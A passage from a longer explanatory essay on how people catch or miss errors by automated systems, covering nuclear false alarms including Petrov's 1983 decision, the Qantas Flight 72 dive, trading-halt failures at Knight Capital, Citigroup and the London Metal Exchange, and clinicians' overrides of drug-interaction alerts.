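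One false alarm may have come within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom, his assistant, rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, and its date is uncertain. Gates's account is usually linked to the 1979 alarm, but the hour and the rising numbers resemble 3 June 1980.

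According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise set off a threat assessment conference because one of the four missiles launched seemed to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers checking their sensors would have found real launches.

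### Petrov had less evidence

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). The Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman intercontinental missile, and then four more.

Petrov had minutes to decide, because the missiles would take about half an hour to arrive and his superiors would need some of that time. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. An empty radar screen in the first few minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm, because a real attack would have looked the same.

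Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had been taught to expect an all-out attack, and so few could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, with good reason. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

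In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), Petrov recalls that he only had to pick up the phone to reach the top commanders, but could not move. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in the same piece that Petrov's protocols required him to report an attack. Petrov correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm.

Accounts differ on how much the decision averted. Lewis thinks following the protocols could have led to a nuclear war. But the satellite system could not launch anything, and Petrov could not order a launch. His superiors and the Soviet leadership would have had to believe the warning and act on it. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to survive a first strike and then retaliate, which made a launch on a satellite warning alone less likely.

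On the other hand, Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an attack in 1983. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations on "a hair trigger". Petrov removed one step towards a launch when the checks on the remaining steps were less dependable than usual. Nobody can quantify how likely those steps were.

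Petrov's main argument would also have failed in 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, which is what he had been trained to expect from a real one. Only the sensor data showed that the warning was false.

### The Qantas crew could not prevent the first dive

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. The Airbus A330 had three units that measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). One began sending false values in short spikes.

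The flight computers had a defence against false angles. They normally averaged the angles from the first two units and compared all three. If one of the first two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), found that this worked very well except when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers could then treat the second spike as genuine, because it arrived as the stored value expired. They responded to a false angle by pushing the nose down.

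Two minutes passed between the first bad data and the dive. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. The captain saw the speed and altitude fluctuating on his own display, so he sensibly flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were independent and steady. But none of the warnings suggested that the flight controls were about to malfunction.

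The nose then dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before he could return it to its altitude. The dive threw people against the ceiling and left at least 119 injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again, though less severely, and the controls again did not respond at first.

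The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, using the standby instruments. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, because people were badly hurt and the aircraft might dive again. They landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. It also concluded that the design flaw was very unlikely to have been able to cause anything worse, because the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft therefore survived largely because the fault was limited. The crew flew the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected and got the injured to hospital. Seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries, but at least 60 seated passengers were not wearing them.

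The dive was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The same type of sensor unit failed in the same way on two other flights without causing a dive. Airbus later redesigned the software so that such a dive could not happen again.

### What the people had to work with

| Case | Time budget | Independent information | Knowledge of the system's weaknesses | Authority to depart from the machine or the rules | Safe way to wait |
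|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Up to about 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Satellites and radars, available at once | Long experience of false indications | NORAD's commander could reject the warning | Mostly: precautions were reversible |
| June 1980 | The same | The same, plus conflicting screens | Two recent failures by 6 June | NORAD could reject the warning, but SAC had to alert its crews | Mostly: crews could start their engines and stay put |
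| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Radar, with a delay | Detailed, from working on the software | Little on paper, by Lewis's account | Partly: others would lose time to decide |
| Qantas 72 | Two minutes before the dive, then none | A second display and standby instruments | None of the flaw that caused the dive | The captain could fly by hand, except for about two seconds | None in the dive, but stable flight afterwards |

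Time helped when people had enough of it to get other evidence. The American officers had the few minutes they needed. The Qantas captain found the bad instrument before the dive, but once the dive began he could only pull on a control that did not respond.

Duty officers' discretion also mattered. In October 1979, a radar indicated that a missile would land off the coast of Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a call that included the defense secretary. The officer considered it but held off, and the object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling from orbit. In June 1980, SAC's duty officers lacked that discretion because their instructions required them to alert the bombers on any sign of attack.

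Reviewers can act on their doubts more easily when they have a safe way to wait. An open-source maintainer can refuse an AI agent's code and leave the software as it was, and the US Strategic Air Command could keep its bombers ready without sending them anywhere. But precautions can look like preparations for an attack. Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm, and in 1980 a US official would not rule out a chain reaction in which each side responded to the other's alerts.

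### Would they have recognised a real attack?

People remember these cases because they turned out well, but reviewers with similar advantages have failed. The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's signal and route in front of them. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges beside the faulty aid, and the airline pilots in the simulator knew the other signs of an engine fire. Independent information helps people catch an error only if they look at it and believe it.

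The warning officers may have done better because they routinely compared sources as part of their job, practising with other command posts several times a day. The routine also carried a risk. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

A harder problem is that every alarm was false. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Someone who dismissed every warning without looking would have had the same perfect record. It shows that the officers could reject false warnings, but not how often they would have rejected a true one. Even the 147 possible threats of 1979 and early 1980, none of them an attack, are too few to settle how likely an alarm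 is to be real. If each had the same independent chance of being an attack, a chance as high as about 2% could still plausibly have produced none.

Wrongly dismissing a real attack would have been costly. SAC could have lost its bombers on the ground, and the president could have lost much of the time available to respond. For Petrov, the choice can be written as a version of the break-even condition. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, r the chance that reporting a false alarm as real leads to a nuclear war, W the loss from that war, and M the additional loss if a warning of a real attack comes late. Dismissing the alarm is better if

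(1 − q)·r·W > q·M

If r is 1% and M is 1% of W (both invented figures), Petrov should dismiss the alarm unless a real attack is more likely than not. If Soviet forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, both r and M were smaller. That makes his decision less momentous than in the legend, but also less of a gamble, especially as the radars would have exposed a mistake within minutes.

Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake, treating a real attack as a false alarm. They asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy could deliberately introduce stray numbers into the system, and officers might then lose the few minutes they had searching for a faulty computer. Brown also told Carter he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one.

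## Do trading halts work better when a machine or a person triggers them?

Trading software can lose a fortune in the few minutes that American warning officers needed to compare their screens with the sensor data. Firms and exchanges therefore rely on automatic limits as well as staff. In the best-documented accidents, automatic limits stopped trades within seconds, while people took 14 minutes in one case and 45 in another. Machines have less of an advantage in deciding when to restart trading.

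### Controls from fastest to slowest

The fastest controls check each order before it leaves the firm. If an order is worth more than a set amount, software might reject it or only show a warning that the trader can click past.

Exchanges can pause trading in a single share or contract. In 2012, US regulators approved a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* describes it as a way to prevent trades after large, sudden price moves in one stock. The system blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

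Market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, stop trading in all US shares. They trigger when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to *5 things you should know about*, a guide from the trading firm Optiver.

A firm can also disconnect its own software from the market. The switch may work instantly, but usually somebody first has to notice a problem and decide it is serious enough to use the switch.

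| Control | Usual trigger | What stops | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on an order | Software checks the order before it leaves the firm | One order | The trader enters a smaller order |
| Exchange pause | Exchange software reacts within seconds | One share or contract | Automatically, after seconds or minutes |
| Market-wide halt | Exchange software reacts to a large fall in the index | All US shares | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day if the fall reaches 20% |
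| A firm's stop switch | Staff notice a problem and disconnect | All the firm's orders | Staff decide |

Exchange managers and regulators can also close a market at their discretion. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) notes that in the United States they have rarely done so to deal with a crisis, so there are few cases to compare with the automatic halts.

### Knight Capital lost $10 million a minute

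Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS went wrong on 1 August 2012.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

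In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them. A more noticeable alert might have worked, so the case is weak evidence of how well people respond to warnings they see.

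When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

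Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could see that something was wrong but could not tell what, because their monitoring screen did not show the limits, send alerts or keep up with heavy trading, and the account mixed positions from several sources. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

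The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common way to fix software, but here it made things worse because orders still arrived with the flag switched on, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. A wrong guess would have done little harm if the team had disconnected the router first.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the business. If the unwanted positions had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, and the same percentage of $2 million is about $140,000. Even if a shutdown had taken another ten seconds, the loss would have been under $2 million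 at the same rates of growth and loss.

The real pace was probably uneven, and ordinary trades in the account could have triggered the limit by mistake. But Knight could have afforded many such mistakes. If each false shutdown had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), it would have taken 4,600 of them, or one every trading day for about 18 years, to cost as much as the accident.

Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, blames the failure mostly on Knight's not retesting Power Peg in 2005. He also doubts that the router needed its own checks for bad orders, because other systems had already checked the orders it received. He compares such checks to having every part of a program check the user's password again.

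Retesting would have prevented the accident, and it was a better way to catch the fault than relying on a trading floor. But the comparison with passwords is weak because the customers' orders were fine when they reached the router. The router created the bad orders, so only a check on its output, or on Knight's total exposure, could have caught them.

### A five-second pause in the 2010 crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the account of the main events from the joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

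At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion. A program sold them at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that just before 2:45:28, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, but bought only 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Orders to buy had fallen from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

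The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes when software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The five-second pause gave people little time to think, but it interrupted the rapid trading and gave buyers' software a chance to return. The recovery did not depend on stopping the seller, because the fund's program kept selling while prices rose. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51.

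One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. Buyers might have come in anyway, because contracts were 5% cheaper than they had been 15 minutes earlier. Individual companies' shares, which had no similar pause at the time, provide a rough comparison. Many kept falling after the E-mini recovered, though they also had fewer buyers to begin with.

Many firms trading those shares had their own automatic pauses, which shut down their software when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to restart it. They did not know whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, or whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms offered to trade only at worse prices, and some stopped buying. Others traded by hand but could handle only a few shares at a time.

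Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but so many withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The automatic pauses had protected each firm, but restarting depended on people who lacked the information to decide quickly.

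### Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings

Citigroup's London business had both warnings and hard stops on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the order came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the value. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a data feed had failed, so the program used a price of −1. The screen therefore showed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other boxes showed the correct total.

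A window then opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, 65 were hard stops and the other 646 could be overridden. The trader overrode all 646 with one click, without reading the whole list, much as clinicians sometimes dismiss drug warnings unread.

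The hard stops blocked any order in a single stock that was worth more than $2 billion or involved more than 200 million shares, which removed $248 billion from the sale. A final confirmation window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard stops | $248 billion |
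| Blocked by the trader in response to 646 warnings | Nothing |
| Blocked by the trader at the final confirmation | Nothing |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces scheduled over the day. Automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion as they were being carried out. Even so, a major index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

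The people assigned to watch for errors did not stop the sale. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the sale ended.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a separate risk display showed that Citigroup had sold about $800 million more than it had bought. The trader had expected it to have bought over $1 billion more than it had sold. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

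The trader missed the error on the entry screen but recognised it within minutes, when a display from another system contradicted what they expected. The slow selling also helped, because most of the order was still unsold when the trader looked. The trader's ability to stop the order was useful here, but only after automatic controls had removed most of the danger.

Better hard stops would have made the switch unnecessary. In 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York introduced a hard stop on the total value of an order. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the entire sale. Citigroup gave its London desk the same limit 11 days after the accident.

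People also have to keep automatic limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order began. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days after the accident.

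Warnings and a hard stop both applied to this error, and the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. A single order cannot show how often warnings stop smaller mistakes or how often a hard stop blocks a legitimate sale.

### Staff switched off the automatic limits on nickel

In March 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority fined the London Metal Exchange £9.2 million for its handling of a nickel crisis in 2022. Insurance Journal's *UK Watchdog Fines London Metal Exchange Over Handling of 2022 Nickel Crisis* (2025) describes this as the regulator's first enforcement action against a UK exchange.

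By 7 March 2022, managers knew the market was in trouble. The price had risen by roughly 60% since the previous day's close, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). A committee considered capping the price but decided against it because of possible "unintended consequences". The concern was real because a price cap can trap traders who need to buy to close a losing position.

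The price rose sharply again before dawn, while only fairly junior staff were on duty. It passed $100,000 a tonne, more than twice the previous close. Markets Media's *FCA Enforces First Fine vs Recognised Investment Exchange* (2025) reports that most of the rise took little over an hour.

The exchange had automatic price bands that slowed such moves. FOW (2025) reports that the staff on duty did not alert senior managers, and that they disabled the bands during the most extreme period. The regulator found that disabling the bands let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. Senior managers suspended trading at 8:15 a.m., after waking up and seeing the price.

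The managers would still have had to decide whether nickel was really worth $100,000, but the bands could have given them more time. The junior staff apparently treated the bands as an obstacle to trading when the bands were most needed. An automatic limit gives much less protection if the people on duty can switch it off without asking anyone.

### When automatic halts spread disorder

Automatic halts can cause trouble, especially when many trigger at once. On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the opening on fears about the Chinese economy. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that price moves triggered 1,278 trading halts that day.

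Most of the halts, about 85% by one estimate in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*, involved exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally value an ETF by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, other safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of those shares from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders could not price the funds properly, the funds fell steeply, and the falls triggered more halts.

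Late openings in New York cannot fully explain the volatility, because a fund that held only shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange was also extremely volatile. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made things worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

The halt system also used bad reference prices. If a security didn't trade in the opening auction, the system took the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as its reference price. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but at the opening the only buyer offers $20 and the lowest asking price is $52. The reference price would be $36. With a band of 20% either side, the system would block any trade above $43.20, including one at the correct price of $50.

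According to the SEC, the exchanges' own analysis found that such midpoints were often skewed and that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. The machine had applied its rule exactly, but to a price that a person would probably have found absurd. Changing the rule was a better remedy than adding reviewers, because no person could have corrected more than a thousand such prices that morning.

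China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both halts took effect on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

In both cases, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the first pause. Many traders probably sold because they feared being unable to sell later, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a shareholder needs cash today, the price is 94 yuan, and trading will close if it falls to 93. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of a closure that would cost her 5 yuan a share, she should accept up to 2 yuan less to sell immediately. But a sale at 92 would push the price past the limit and help cause the closure she fears.

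In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to show that traders who expect a halt may bring their trades forward, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a later model, and found that a circuit breaker can lower prices before it triggers.

These models explain how a rush could happen, but not how much of China's fall it caused. Investors were also worried about a weaker currency and the approaching end of a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices fell further later that month without the circuit breaker.

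China's two limits were also unusually close together. In the United States, the index has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second. The first halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, but the index never fell far enough to trigger the second. The United States avoided the rapid second closure that China had, though traders may still have rushed to sell before the first halt.

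Letting a person decide when to halt trading has an advantage over a published limit, because traders have no exact price to race towards. But traders who know that someone might close the market at any moment may also leave early. Making the halt short is a more dependable solution. Few people would sell at a bad price to avoid a five-second halt, but doing so can be worthwhile if the market would otherwise close on them until the next day.

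### Stopping is easier than restarting

Software can stop an order that is too large, or halt a market when prices move too fast, without diagnosing the problem. Restarting trading safely often requires finding the cause. Knight's team needed to discover that one server was missing a piece of code. With the router disconnected, they could have looked for the fault while losing some business, which would have cost far less than $10 million a minute.

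A person who can restart a system can also undo a correct automatic halt. At Citigroup, the desk that failed to act on the alerts had authority to release suspended orders. If its staff had released them to get trading moving, they would have put up to $163 billion of shares back on sale. An automatic pause for an AI agent would have the same problem if a user could end it with one careless click.

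When an entire market stops, traders have to return together, because a firm that resumes buying alone may be the only buyer for everyone who wants to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend short automatic pauses followed by an auction, in which the exchange collects buy and sell orders before trading resumes. Traders then don't have to rush to be first, and no firm has to decide alone that the danger has passed.

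The right length for a pause is harder to automate. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee that reviewed the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it could be too short after major news. Software can detect that prices are falling quickly but may not be able to tell whether the cause is a runaway program or the outbreak of a war. People can tell the difference if they have time to find out what has happened, and a short automatic pause that officials can extend would give them some time.

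When a halt comes late, people must also decide which trades to cancel. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the earlier level but let many other bad trades stand. Traders complained that the process was not transparent, and regulators found that uncertainty about cancellations can discourage firms from trading during a crisis. The London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades and kept the market closed for eight days. Financial firms sued, saying the cancellations had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

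## Do clinicians catch errors when a computer warns them?

Doctors override about four out of five drug-interaction warnings from hospital computers. Many of these warnings concern orders that are fine, and doctors are right to dismiss those. We can't tell from the override rate whether the warnings help patients unless someone also checks which ones doctors should have followed.

### How a prescribing alert works

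When a doctor types in an order for a drug, software checks it against the patient's record and a database of rules. It looks for allergies, other drugs that interact with the new one, doses outside the usual range, duplicate prescriptions, and drugs that are risky for someone of the patient's age or with weak kidneys. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often by picking a reason such as "will monitor". The order waits until the doctor responds, so the time pressure comes from the doctor's workload.

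*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode alerts at rates from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined later studies with earlier ones and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-drug interaction alerts.

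In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied widely.

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
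| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

### Why a high override rate can be good

Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts and ten of them matter. If the doctor heeds only those ten, the override rate is 90%. A doctor who dismisses 90 alerts at random has the same override rate but misses about nine of the ten that matter.

Real studies differ almost as much in how many overrides they judge appropriate. Two studies in the review by Poly and colleagues took place in intensive care units in 2016, and clinicians in both overrode roughly 90% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of these overrides appropriate in one study and 82% appropriate in the other. The clinicians may have behaved differently, but the reviewers probably also used different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they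 applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

The reviewers who approved of most overrides also looked for harm after 2,448 overrides of all kinds in six units. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events for every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. Appropriate overrides were much more common, so they still preceded about 55 of the roughly 130 events. Doctors sometimes accept a risk because the patient needs the drug, and some of those patients are harmed.

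Those numbers don't prove that heeding the alerts would have prevented the events, because patients whose doctors wrongly dismissed an alert may have been sicker or on more dangerous drugs. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier analysis of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, which found only seven adverse drug events. These events were more likely after a mistaken override.

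Even alerts rated most severe can be mostly unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts came from one pairing of blood thinners. The alerts were unhelpful partly because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could presumably warn about two drugs the patient was not taking at the same time.

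Other alerts are wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, most of them rated severe, and found that 17% had inappropriate content. Twenty-eight warned that a patient might get too much potassium from products that contain very little of it, including a laxative.

A correct alert can also come too late to be useful, because the doctor is already dealing with the problem. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In those cases the doctor had not acted, so the alerts flagged problems that someone had missed.

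Counting overrides can also hide useful responses, because a hospital's software might record an override when a doctor orders a test but keeps the drug. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* followed 154 hospital patients whose prescriptions triggered warnings about this. Doctors changed the drugs of only three, each after a heart tracing showed a clear abnormality, but most patients had a tracing within a week. Some would presumably have had one anyway, but ordering a tracing and keeping the drug is a reasonable response to such a warning.

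### Do the alerts prevent harm?

Few trials have compared patients whose doctors get drug-interaction alerts with patients whose doctors don't. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts had a modest effect on prescribing. They did not significantly reduce harmful interactions, but the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from a 44% fall in the odds to a 34% rise. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could be due to chance.

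Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies they reviewed, and patients did better in seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes.

The two reviews are compatible. Bell and colleagues included many kinds of alert and studies without randomisation, and they counted favourable studies, which gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large trial. Some prescribing alerts probably help patients, but the case for interaction alerts, which doctors complain about most, is weaker. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured patient outcomes.

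### A child received 39 times the right dose

In 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, but a nurse gave him about 39. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, later interviewed the people involved for a book on computers in medicine.

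The error began when a pharmacist told the doctor to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, according to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015). She typed 160, but the system kept the unit from her first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied 160 milligrams by Garcia's weight. Each pill contained 160 milligrams, so the order came to about 38.5 pills, one for each kilogram he weighed.

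The software detected the overdose and showed the doctor an alert, which she dismissed. *Alert Fatigue* reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". The advice was bad but understandable, since there were 30,000 pop-up alerts a month for doctors at UCSF and 160,000 for pharmacists, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* According to Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, the system also had no way to distinguish a serious error from a trivial one, so a 39-fold overdose did not stand out.

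The order then went to the pharmacist, who also dismissed an alert. The order contained the number the pharmacist expected, 160. Seegert reports Wachter's explanation that staff saw the number they expected and missed the wrong unit beside it. The pharmacist had asked for the correction, and may have been less suspicious of the result for that reason.

A robot then packed the pills and put a bar code on each packet. A pharmacist filling the order by hand would have had to count out 39 pills for one dose, and might have wondered why. The robot could only check that what it packed matched the order.

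The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to her and she thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. Levitt scanned a packet instead, and the screen confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. His mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, which made the number seem less strange.

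Scanning the bar code could not settle Levitt's doubt, because it compared the packet with the order, and the order was wrong. Using the Patriot battery's software to check its own classification would have had the same flaw. Levitt could have got independent information from the head nurse, a pharmacist on the phone or a printed dosing guide. Any of them would have taken her a few minutes, and Seegert adds that some staff fear looking incompetent if they question an order.

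Garcia swallowed all the pills. Staff discovered the error later, when he became anxious and mildly confused and told them he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

Only the two alerts checked the dose against what a patient should take, and both worked as designed. But the people who received them had learned from thousands of others that alerts rarely mattered. Wachter proposes reviewing the alerts and removing those that people always dismiss.

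One overdose can't show how many others the same alerts prevented. Wachter said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that he thinks patients are far safer with computers than without them. A handwritten order for one pill would have avoided this overdose, but bad handwriting causes other errors.

### A block that doctors could barely get past

A hospital can make warnings harder to dismiss if doctors dismiss them too easily. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic in Garcia's overdose, because taking both makes serious bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as calling this one of the very few interactions that "have been shown to matter".

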